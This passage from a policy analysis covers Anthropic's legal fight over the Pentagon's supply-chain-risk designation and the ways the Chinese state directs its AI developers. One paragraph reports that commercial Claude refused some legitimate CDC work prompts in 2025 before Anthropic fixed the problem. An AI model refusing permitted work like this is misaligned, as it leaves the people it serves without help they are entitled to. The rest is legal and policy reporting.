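It is unclear how far OpenAI's terms differ from those Anthropic wanted. OpenAI told Biddle that its signed agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. The first two sound much like Anthropic's limits. OpenAI may have accepted all lawful uses and then listed things it understood to be already unlawful or against Pentagon policy, which would barely restrict the Pentagon. Amodei, who was not a neutral judge at the time, took roughly this view in a leaked message to staff,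 calling the safety arrangements in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". Outsiders cannot settle the question while the oversight section is blacked out.

### Other suppliers and the removal of Claude

The Pentagon's classified-network agreements of 1 May included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX (the owner of xAI) and Reflection, a start-up that builds open models, according to the German broadcaster DW. A Pentagon official said that some of the companies had active contracts while others had only agreements, with formal contracts to follow, according to the Miami Herald. The Pentagon did not disclose what it was paying.

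At least one of these suppliers seems to have won some protection. The Commercial Dispatch reported, citing a person familiar with the supplier's agreement, that the text called for human oversight of missions in which AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously, and for use consistent with constitutional rights. Michael told CNBC that relying on a single company would have been irresponsible. Avoiding that reliance is sensible, and the Pentagon could have decided to do so without a ban.

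Replacing Claude took time, and Biddle recounts a Wall Street Journal report from March that Central Command had used it in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification". This did not breach the ban, because Hegseth had required Anthropic to keep supplying the department for up to six months. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the company's tools had played a part in an American strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war, he said he did not know. His answer is consistent with Lin's finding that Anthropic cannot see what the military does with its models.

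The 180 days ended at the start of September. Biddle reports that by then, tools that were developed from the 2025 prototypes were in use across the Pentagon's classified networks. Most classified work had therefore probably moved to other models, though some units or contractors may not have removed Claude on time.

### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth had relied on two statutes with similar wording. Congress passed the first in 2010 to protect sensitive military systems and the second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, in 2018. Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

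| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| With what effect | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" its operation | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its operation |
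| Court that heard the challenge | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of appeals for the D.C. Circuit, which has exclusive jurisdiction |
| Outcome | Judge Lin set the designation aside on 27 August 2026 | The court upheld the exclusion on 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |

According to PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*, Lin provisionally sided with Anthropic in March, and the administration removed the labels she had ruled on and let government employees and contractors keep using Claude. But on 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing military procurement during a war. Defence contractors therefore still could not use Claude on Pentagon contracts,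 according to MeriTalk.

### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes, but found that it had punished Anthropic for criticising it, which the First Amendment forbids.

By August the government had given up much of its original case. It no longer claimed that Anthropic had secret access to models on military systems, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic to protect the integrity of its models, because the company had been hostile in the press and had criticized the department's views on AI. Lin treated this argument as close to an admission, since it made the company's speech the reason for the penalty.

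She also concluded that the officials did not believe their own warning. Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Claude as essential to national security. Michael had kept negotiating after the designation, and by April the White House was discussing cooperation on Mythos. People do not usually behave this way towards a company they expect to sabotage them. A more charitable reading of Michael's email is that the designation was a bargaining tactic and he still hoped for a deal. That reading does not help the government, because the statute lets the secretary exclude a supplier to reduce a risk but not to gain leverage.

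The government lost on most other points too. Lin held that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252 and that the Fifth Amendment entitled it to a hearing before the penalty. The statute requires a finding that no milder measure was reasonably available, but she found nothing in the record about which ones the department had considered. She also ruled that the statute did not allow Hegseth to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded the president's own authority.

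### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Four weeks later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the 2018 act. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. They agreed that Anthropic probably meant well but considered this irrelevant, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They used dictionaries to define "manipulate" as merely to arrange, operate or control something skilfully, and "deny" as to decline to allow something. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, so on this reading it manipulates the product to deny a function.

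The majority did not think it mattered that Anthropic has no remote off switch, because the Pentagon will keep needing new versions, Anthropic trains each of them, and the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Katsas had made the same point at the hearing in May, saying that AI three months from now "will be totally different from the AI of today", as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported. This is a good answer to the claim that a delivered model is out of the company's control, particularly as the Pentagon wants new models within 30 days of release. It is a weaker explanation of why Anthropic should be treated differently from OpenAI and Google, which also train every new version of their models. The Pentagon also tests each version of Claude before using it.

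The court also relied on past incidents in which Claude's restrictions had stopped it from doing what government users asked. In the San Francisco case, government lawyers repeatedly mentioned a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Lin found that the CDC had been using the ordinary commercial Claude, that the model had refused some prompts, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The incident shows that training can get in the way of legitimate government work, but it is little evidence about Claude Gov, which the CDC was not using.

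The majority excused the lack of advance notice as harmless. The department had sent Anthropic its supporting materials on 19 March, and Hegseth considered the company's response before refusing to change the decision on 3 June. His review was a weak safeguard because he had already announced on 27 February that "this decision is final".

On free speech, the majority noted that the Pentagon gave Anthropic a $200 million agreement even though the company had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and that the department acted only when Anthropic refused the contract term. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the passage in which the judges dismissed Hegseth's insults as "pungent statements" and concluded that "the nub of this dispute was contractual".

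Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing, dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the neighbouring terms, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that Congress had meant deliberate, deceptive subversion, which does not describe a supplier that openly states and enforces its restrictions. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat". She did not reach the free-speech question because she thought the statute did not authorise the exclusion.

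The text partly supports each side. "Any person" is plainly broader than "an adversary", and "extract data" does not obviously require malice, which helps the majority. But the majority's definition covers nearly every software company that sells a product with built-in limits. OpenAI, for example, says that its tools refuse uses that cross its published red lines, so it too trains a product to deny a function that the Pentagon might want. On the majority's reading, OpenAI is safe from designation mainly because the secretary is satisfied with its contract. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, argues in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision turns a protection against foreign espionage into a means of coercing suppliers.

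### Where the rulings conflict

The statutes' different wording explains part of the disagreement. According to Bot Mutiny, the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower statute. A company can be "any person" without being "an adversary", so both courts could be right about the definitions.

It is harder for both courts to be right about the First Amendment, which is the same under either statute. The majority's chronology is strong evidence that Anthropic's refusal set off the exclusion. Michael's memo is strong evidence that Anthropic's public criticism contributed, because he listed the press campaign among the reasons the risk had increased. If both played a part, the First Amendment question depends largely on which measure a court is examining. The Pentagon would very likely have stopped buying Claude whatever Anthropic told the press. A disagreement over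 terms alone is much less likely to have led it to forbid every military contractor from any dealings with the company. Lin was reviewing that wider ban and the president's order, whereas the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. In its petition, the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, supports the petition, arguing from the act's history that the judges relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words describe different threats. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive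 Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed panels that sided with the executive. Three cases are not many, but they suggest that the September ruling may not last.

### Whether a supplier may limit lawful uses

Fifteen outside groups filed briefs supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, including former service secretaries, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google. Only Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, filed in support of the Pentagon. The Pentagon's case is better than this imbalance suggests.

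Military commanders plan operations around equipment they expect to work. If a supplier keeps the right to decide which lawful missions its product may serve, commanders have to consider what the supplier thinks of the mission and whether the current or next version of the product will fail them. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a "mission-critical" vendor that reserves control over lawful uses. The worry is greater for AI than for most equipment because a model can be trained to refuse some tasks, and nobody can fully inspect it to find out which ones. Anthropic's suggestion that officials could call for an exception illustrated the problem.

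Anthropic's best reply is that a customer who dislikes the terms can buy elsewhere. Hegseth himself told Amodei on 24 February that the department had many other vendors. Anthropic had offered more than once to help move the military off Claude if the department wanted another supplier. The Pentagon could have let the agreement lapse and required its contractors, through their own contracts, to use something else. Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, similarly observed that the Pentagon had passed over "ordinary procurement channels" for a rarely used statute.

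Ending the Pentagon's own contract would not have removed Claude from products that other companies sell to it. The D.C. Circuit accepted that checking every contractor's use of Claude would have meant "delay, expense, and uncertainty". These problems justify some means of reaching subcontractors. But Hegseth was willing to leave Claude on military networks for up to six months during a war. In that time, the Pentagon could have asked a fair number of contractors whether they used Claude.

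The argument about vetoes is a convincing reason for the Pentagon not to buy Claude. It does not show that Anthropic is a security threat, which the Pentagon had to claim in order to exclude the company from other firms' work. Anthropic's reply would be much less persuasive if no competitor had a comparable model.

### Continued use by intelligence agencies

Anthropic came close to that position in April, when it announced Mythos. Before letting anyone outside the company use the model, it briefed senior officials in several agencies. It later gave government partners access and committed resources to securing critical software at no cost to its national security customers. Lin cited press reports indicating that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying Mythos, and that the White House budget office was preparing rules for other agencies.

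The NSA report stands out because the NSA is part of the department that had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk six weeks earlier. The phase-out period allowed the department to keep using the Anthropic products it already had, but that does not explain why one of its agencies would install a new Anthropic model. The deployment may have fallen outside the 2018 act if the NSA paid nothing, since the act deals with procurement, or officials may have made an exception. The government gave Lin no evidence explaining why it wanted to work with Anthropic on such projects.

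The government could have argued that its trust in a model depends on the task. An agency might reasonably let a model search for software flaws under close supervision but refuse to rely on it in combat. That distinction is hard to reconcile with a memo describing Anthropic as a "hostile party" whose models might contain hidden back doors, because a back door would be especially dangerous in the NSA's networks.

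There is little evidence of what the CIA or other intelligence agencies did after February, though the government did not dispute that they had been using Claude since 2024. The press reports about the NSA rely on unnamed sources. They are credible mainly because the government had strong reason to deny them in court and apparently offered nothing to contradict them.

### What refusal cost each side

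Anthropic kept its two limits but lost its Pentagon agreement and, while the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, cannot take part in other companies' work for the Pentagon. It had told the court that customers might cancel contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The judges' phrase "relatively contained" seems about right for a company now worth more than a trillion dollars. The indirect losses could be larger. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome suggest that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, which is more than the ruling requires. A contractor with a few Claude subscriptions and a large Pentagon contract may well drop the subscriptions rather than risk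 the contract.

The refusal probably did little to prevent the uses Anthropic objected to. Other developers accepted "any lawful use" within weeks or months, and any protection against those uses now depends on terms in their contracts that the public mostly cannot read. Anthropic did show that the government would not, or could not, order it to comply. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act but then excluded the company instead, which left the military with less access to Claude than it had under the terms he rejected.

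That choice hurt the Pentagon as well. It gave up a model that Hegseth admired, spent part of a war replacing it, and lost Anthropic's contractual briefings on what its future models would be able to do. It gained more suppliers and sent all of them a clear warning. The warning seems to have worked, at least on Google, which signed in spring. It may also make a cautious company hesitate to let its product become important to the military, since a supplier that the Pentagon hardly uses has less to fear from a disagreement.

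An American developer can therefore refuse the Pentagon if it can survive without defence work. Anthropic had many commercial customers and, from April, a model that parts of the government wanted badly enough to overlook the designation. A start-up that earned most of its money from military contracts would have had to sign by the five o'clock deadline.

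## How the Chinese state directs its technology companies

Most of China's leading AI developers are privately owned. DeepSeek's founder controls the company, Alibaba and Tencent have private and foreign shareholders, and Moonshot AI and MiniMax started with venture capital. The sector is state-directed, which means private owners keep control but officials use laws, money, licences and personal pressure to influence what the companies build, whom they sell to and who may invest. In a state-owned sector, such as Chinese oil or banking, the government holds the controlling shares and appoints the managers.

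In *Beyond Ownership* (2015), the legal scholars Curtis Milhaupt and Wentong Zheng argued that ownership is a poor guide to state control in China. Large private companies also depend on official favour, and state-owned ones often have more freedom than outsiders assume. A better guide is what officials can obtain through each method of directing companies.

### What the security laws oblige companies to do

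American officials most often cite the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017). Article 7 obliges every organisation and citizen to support and assist state intelligence work, and Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for that help. Under Article 16, officers with the right papers may enter restricted premises, question people, and examine or take relevant files and materials. They may also requisition vehicles, communications equipment and buildings, which they must return and pay for. Anyone who obstructs them risks up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution in serious cases.

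A model's weights could plausibly count as "materials", so an intelligence officer could probably demand a copy. Military intelligence agencies have the same powers as civilian ones. But the law covers only intelligence work, so it does not apply to an army unit that wants a model to plan its deliveries. It also does not clearly let an agency order a company to train a new model.

Experts disagree about how much the National Intelligence Law changed. Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, objected that it placed "ill-defined and open-ended" obligations on companies. The Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* says the law codifies existing practice but also adds significant new principles. Jeremy Daum, who runs the website China Law Translate, thinks foreign commentators read too much into Article 7, which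 states a general duty to help "in accordance with the law". In 2018 the telecoms company Huawei obtained a legal opinion that Chinese law did not let the government order it to install back doors. Donald Clarke, an American specialist in Chinese law, replied that the wording matters little when no court will enforce its limits against the party's leaders. Clarke's point matters more for a company facing a determined official, though the wording may still help it against a junior one.

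The *National Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015), translated by DigiChina, is older and equally broad. Its Article 77 requires companies to give security agencies "necessary support and assistance", according to a summary by WireScreen, a corporate data provider.

The data law of 2021 is more precise. DigiChina's translation, *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), defines data as any record of information in electronic or other form, which would include a model's weights. Police and state security agencies may obtain data to protect national security or investigate crimes after "strict approval procedures", and companies must cooperate. DigiChina's *Five Important Takeaways From China's Draft Data Security Law* suggested that this procedure could be a step towards limiting the intelligence law. The final law kept the procedure but left the details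 to other state rules, so a company cannot tell from the law who must approve a request. The fine for refusing is 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (about $7,000 to $74,000), with smaller fines for the managers responsible. These amounts are negligible for a company like Alibaba, so any fear of refusing must come from something else.

Neither law is designed to supply the armed forces. The National Defence Law, which China revised in 2020, gives organisations a general duty to support defence. It also lets the state requisition equipment, facilities and "other property" for defence mobilisation, with compensation. That power could perhaps cover a data centre or a model, but it is meant for emergencies.

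A 2021 regulation requires a company that learns of a software flaw in its own product to report it to the industry ministry within two days. Later that year, an Alibaba engineer found a severe flaw in Log4j, free software that companies around the world use. Alibaba told the American foundation that maintains Log4j before it told the ministry, which then suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba's cloud division for six months. An AI developer in Hangzhou whose model found flaws in other companies' software would probably also be expected to report them to the ministry, even though the two-day duty covers only the developer's own products.

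### Party committees and one per cent shareholdings

The Communist Party requires any workplace with three or more full members to form a party organisation, and company law obliges businesses to provide the conditions for its activities. By the party's own count, 73 per cent of private companies had one at the end of 2017.

Party organisations have much less formal power in private companies than in state-owned ones. In a state-owned company, the party committee discusses major decisions before the board takes them. In a private company, the party's constitution tells the organisation to guide and supervise the business in obeying the law, but gives it no vote on strategy. The organisation can still pass messages between the party and the company, particularly if the party secretary is also a senior executive.

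ByteDance, which created TikTok, already had a party committee when regulators ordered it in April 2018 to close a popular joke-sharing app over vulgar content. Its chief executive, Zhang Yiming, apologised publicly, promised to strengthen the party's work in the company and said it would increase its content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. The committee alone had evidently not ensured that ByteDance complied, and it took the regulators' power to close an app to obtain these commitments.

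Small state shareholdings with special rights, known as "golden shares", give the government a more formal way to direct companies. According to Sayari (2026), which sells corporate records, they let media companies grow with private and foreign money while the government keeps some influence. NZ Herald reports that a fund set up by China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, bought 1 per cent of an Alibaba subsidiary to tighten control over content on a video site and a web browser. The subsidiary also appointed a director with the same name as a mid-level official at the regulator. In 2021, a state entity took 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and a seat on its board.

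In 2016 China's media regulator advised state investors to demand a stake of at least 1 per cent, a board seat and the right to review content. It is unclear what rights they obtained in many of these deals. The documented rights cover what users see, and do not include testing or running a model. A state investor's director may still hear about a product long before its launch, while American officials mostly lack this kind of disclosure.

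### State money, computing and chips

The state is now the main source of investment capital for young Chinese companies. State-affiliated investors supplied more than 90 per cent of the capital committed to China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79 per cent in 2021, according to data from the provider Zerone reported in *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026). These figures cover all industries. The money comes through national funds, local funds, state-owned companies and privately managed funds, and these investors have different goals.

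DeepSeek shows that a successful developer can limit the state's share. It raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) in June 2026. The press had expected a state semiconductor fund to lead the round, but the founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in about 20 billion yuan himself and kept control (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*). The national AI industry fund got about 0.28 per cent, according to company records cited in Eastmoney's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026). That stake was worth roughly 1.1 billion yuan at the valuation Jiang gives.

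State investors played a larger part in the next funding round, in October. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* lists some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions among the participants. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) names two of them, the state-owned telephone companies China Mobile and China Telecom. Their investment gives the government more people with a reason to ask DeepSeek questions, but nothing suggests that Liang has lost control.

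Officials also steer companies by subsidising computing. Several cities give start-ups vouchers for time on local data centres. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that some provinces had cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips. Government contracts matter too. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) found that private firms have won most of the PLA's contracts for tools based on DeepSeek's models.

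Chinese officials have pressed companies harder over chips. In September 2025 the internet regulator told companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to stop testing and ordering a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, according to the Financial Times. A month earlier, the newspaper had reported that officials encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips. After repeated failures, DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and used Huawei's to run the model. The officials' encouragement, apparently not backed by a legal order, delayed one of China's best models.

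### Government review before launch

Since August 2023, China has required companies that offer generative AI services to the Chinese public to complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the internet regulator if the services could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, the rule covers general-purpose chatbots. The company applies to the regulator's provincial office, which examines the application and passes it to the national office. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the national process.

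Most of the testing concerns what a model writes. A technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 kinds of risk, starting with violations of "core socialist values" and including discrimination, infringement of other people's rights and commercial misconduct. A developer must prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and its model must give acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of a random sample. In a separate test, the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse, but no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer. The second limit stops a developer from passing by making the model refuse everything.

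Regulators do some of the testing themselves. In 2024 the Financial Times reported that officials had visited an AI company's office to question its model. The model failed at first, and the company had to guess why and took months to pass. The regulator can also require a company to explain the source, size and type of its training data, how its workers labelled the data, and how the algorithm works. No American agency has a comparable general power over frontier developers.

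But the process would probably miss the most dangerous models. The ability to break into computer networks is not among the 31 risks, though American testers specifically look for it. The rules also exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. A developer in Hangzhou with an unreleased model that can break into a bank's network has no duty under these rules to tell the regulator until it wants to launch a public service.

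### Foreign deals, exports and travel

Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, tried to leave China. It moved its office from Beijing to Singapore in July 2025, and in December Meta announced that it would buy the company and close its Chinese operations, according to Fortune (2026). The price was about $2 billion. In March 2026 China's economic planning agency summoned two of the founders to Beijing, questioned them about foreign investment rules and told them they could not leave the country, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. A month later the agency prohibited the acquisition in a one-line statement, as Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) reported.

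Moving the company's legal home to Singapore did not protect it, because Chinese officials could still summon its founders and considered its technology Chinese. A founder who wants to avoid this would have to leave China earlier, before the company is valuable enough for officials to intervene.

The government has since made leaving harder. Leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have faced travel restrictions since the beginning of 2026, according to a September Bloomberg report summarized in Ukrainian by InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). The spouses and children of certain executives must now get permission too, even for short trips. American officials ordinarily have no such power over AI researchers. The restrictions give the Chinese state influence over people as well as companies, though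 they may also persuade ambitious graduates to start their careers abroad.

Export policy has turned out milder than officials first suggested. In mid-2026 the commerce ministry talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Reuters' sources said the talks covered both closed and open models and that officials had raised the idea of punishing leaks under national security law (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). The sources also said Chinese officials were deeply worried that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos against them.

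In October the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of restricted and prohibited exports. Stan (2026) reports the details in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, citing a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. The draft would cover large models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations to train, have more than two trillion parameters, or have capabilities among the world's top ten. The draft would ban exports of models trained on the state's "core data" and of agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work.

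Selling access to a model over the internet would remain free of these controls, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft is more permissive on this point than the American controls on Fable in June, which covered remote use. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, gives the official argument that China now exports enough technology to need such a list and that companies can still export restricted items if they comply.

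Six days after the draft appeared, the account Stan quotes announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and could release open models and license them abroad. The draft was open for public comment until 15 November, so the companies had registered under rules that were not yet final. American developers have likewise followed rules that are officially voluntary. It is unclear whether the companies persuaded the ministries not to impose stricter limits or the ministries had already decided that making Chinese models popular abroad mattered more than secrecy.

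### Military-civil fusion

China's policy of military-civil fusion has two main aims, according to *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025). The policy is meant to let the PLA use technology and resources from the civilian economy, and to make the defence industry more competitive by letting civilian suppliers bid for its contracts.

Military-civil fusion works in nearly the opposite direction to an earlier policy. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged state-owned defence companies to make civilian goods, to help the economy and make the companies more efficient. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015, and in 2017 he set up and chaired a central commission to oversee it.

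Chinese leaders now use the term less in public. McFaul and colleagues find that the reasons are unclear but that the goals have not changed. American sanctions are a plausible reason, since companies gain little from publicizing their role in a policy that can get them sanctioned. The preferred phrase is now an "integrated national strategic system", and the party's recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan call for strengthening this system, including in emerging technologies.

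Much of the policy consists of incentives, although it is sometimes described as conscripting every Chinese company. Registered military suppliers can gain subsidies and prestige, and a company that does well on a public contract may be invited to bid for more profitable private ones. McFaul and colleagues describe the results of a decade of procurement reform as mixed. They also could not tell whether the policy explains how many private firms now sell AI to the PLA, since the PLA might have bought from them anyway.

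### Whether a company can refuse

In 2019 Christopher Ford, then an assistant secretary of state, argued that China's technology giants had no meaningful ability to refuse if party officials asked for their help. Other American officials have made the same claim about any Chinese company and any technology.

There is good evidence that the Chinese state directs its technology companies. In October 2020 Jack Ma, Alibaba's co-founder, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Within two weeks they had halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, which would have been the largest in history. Ma largely disappeared from public life, and in 2021 the competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan. No Chinese company has brought a lawsuit against the state comparable to Anthropic's against the Pentagon, and the founders of Manus could not wait abroad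 while their lawyers argued their case.

Yet companies do withhold data from the state. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and Tencent had refused to give their customers' loan data to a credit-scoring company backed by the central bank. Although the central bank is powerful and wanted the data badly, it had to wait years. It prevailed only when regulators forced Ant to restructure after the cancelled listing, by which time the country's leaders had turned against the company for other reasons.

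Chinese technology companies probably evade the state's directions more often than they refuse them. InternetUA relays a report that China's internet regulator was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot AI on suspicion of passing users' requests to Claude, Anthropic's model. The suspicion may be wrong, but the regulator would not need to investigate if it already knew what happened inside these companies. Officials similarly learned late about the Log4j vulnerability, which Alibaba, one of the country's largest companies, already knew about.

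Different parts of the Chinese state also have conflicting aims. Cities and provinces fund rival AI companies and data centres, partly because a successful local company helps an official's career. In July 2025 Xi complained about this, asking whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. A company that dislikes one local government's terms may get better ones from another. Within the national government, a security official may want to keep a model secret while a commerce official wants it used worldwide.

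Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai argued in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021) that American officials had often treated military-civil fusion as an accomplished fact when it was still an aspiration. If companies automatically gave the PLA whatever it wanted, Beijing would not have needed to spend years trying to get them to work together. Angela Huyue Zhang's *High Wire* (2024) describes Chinese regulation of technology companies as swinging between leniency and sudden crackdowns, partly because top leaders learn about problems late.

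The claim therefore holds for a direct demand from the top leadership, which no Chinese company could openly refuse for long. But it is wrong about most of what companies and officials do, because leaders make few such demands and cannot ask for something they have never heard of. The state can also take a copy of a model more easily than it can make the model's engineers improve it. An unwilling company can assign its weaker staff to a government project, deliver late, or say that the model isn't ready, and an official without technical knowledge will struggle to prove otherwise.

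### How Russia differs

Russia relies more on ownership than China does. Its two best-known families of language models come from Sberbank, a majority state-owned bank that develops GigaChat, and Yandex, a private internet company. In 2019 Yandex gave a new foundation the power to block large share sales and transfers of important technology, much like a Chinese golden share. After Russia invaded Ukraine, many of Yandex's engineers emigrated, and in 2024 its Dutch parent sold the Russian business to a group of Russian investors at a steep discount. The Kremlin has only two important developers to oversee, but neither is close to the frontier. China has many private developers with large markets and plenty of capital, so its government can punish one without losing the industry, and competition among them keeps their models good enough to be useful to the state.

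### China's five forms of access

China's means of obtaining each form of access can be compared with those of the United States. As before, some entries are possibilities rather than known cases.

| Form | Consent | Purchase | Compulsion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | A developer submits a model to a state research institute's benchmark | Trials before a government contract | Content tests before a public launch |
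| Disclosure | Executives brief leaders at a closed meeting | Information that state funds receive as shareholders | Explaining training data to the regulator; reporting software flaws within two days |
| Use | Agencies download an open-weight model | PLA contracts for tools based on DeepSeek | Requisition for defence mobilisation |
| Direction | A company follows national plans in the hope of favour | Computing vouchers and cheap power for users of Chinese chips | Blocking a foreign sale; export licensing, if the draft becomes final |
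| Ownership | A company accepts a golden share | The national AI fund's stake in DeepSeek | Forced transfer of shares |

China's clearest advantage over the United States is its power to direct companies. Officials can block a sale, keep a founder in the country and push a laboratory towards domestic chips, often without publishing a legal reason. China's advantage in inspecting AI models is smaller than it appears, because the compulsory tests mostly concern political content and take place just before a public launch. American testers with a voluntary agreement may learn more than Chinese officials do about an unreleased model's ability to attack a network.

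Compulsion also contributes less to the military's use of AI than one would expect from the intelligence law. There is no well-documented case of the PLA requisitioning a frontier model. Like other armies, the PLA advertises its requirements and pays suppliers, and it can download many of the best Chinese models without the developers' permission.

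## What China's military gets from private AI companies

The PLA buys much of its AI through publicly advertised contracts. Its procurement website carries around 25,000 notices a day, according to Cheung and Lau, and thousands of those published since 2023 concern AI. Units issue requests for proposals to describe what they want and invite bids, then publish award notices naming the winner and usually the price. These documents are the best public evidence of what military-civil fusion has delivered to the armed forces.

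### Who won the contracts

McFaul and colleagues at CSET collected 2,857 award notices for AI-related goods and services from January 2023 to December 2024. They found the notices with keyword searches and a language model, and checked some of the model's output by hand. Their broad definition of "AI-related" includes drones, virtual-reality training and logistics systems as well as language models. Of the 3,789 organisations listed as bidders, 1,560 won at least one contract and 338 won two or more.

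McFaul and colleagues looked closely only at the 338 repeat winners, which they sorted into three groups. One group, nontraditional vendors, consists of suppliers that are neither state-owned defence companies nor research institutions. In practice, the researchers put a company in this group if it reported no state ownership.

| | Organisations | Contracts won | Total value | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
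| State-owned companies | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

Nontraditional vendors won the most contracts, but state-owned companies won more than twice as much money. The monetary totals cover only contracts with a published price, and the number of contracts for state-owned companies is an estimate based on their total and average values. China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned maker of radars and military electronics, won 90 contracts. The most successful nontraditional vendor, iFlytek Digital, won 20, including one for a speech-processing and translation system.

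State-owned companies do not seem to win automatically, and the figures do not suggest that private bidders are included only to make the process look competitive. State-owned companies won 63 per cent of the contracts they bid for, and nontraditional vendors won 61 per cent. The true rates are lower because the notices list only the three most competitive bids.

Most of these vendors are small, and two-thirds of them started after 2010. The leading ones after iFlytek Digital were PIESAT, which works with satellite data, and JOUAV, which makes drones. Neither is a frontier developer. Only five of the repeat winners have their headquarters in Zhejiang, the province where Alibaba and DeepSeek are based. In its public purchases in 2023 and 2024, the PLA bought AI mainly from defence contractors, not from the companies that build China's best models. The data end a month before DeepSeek released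 R1, the model that made it famous.

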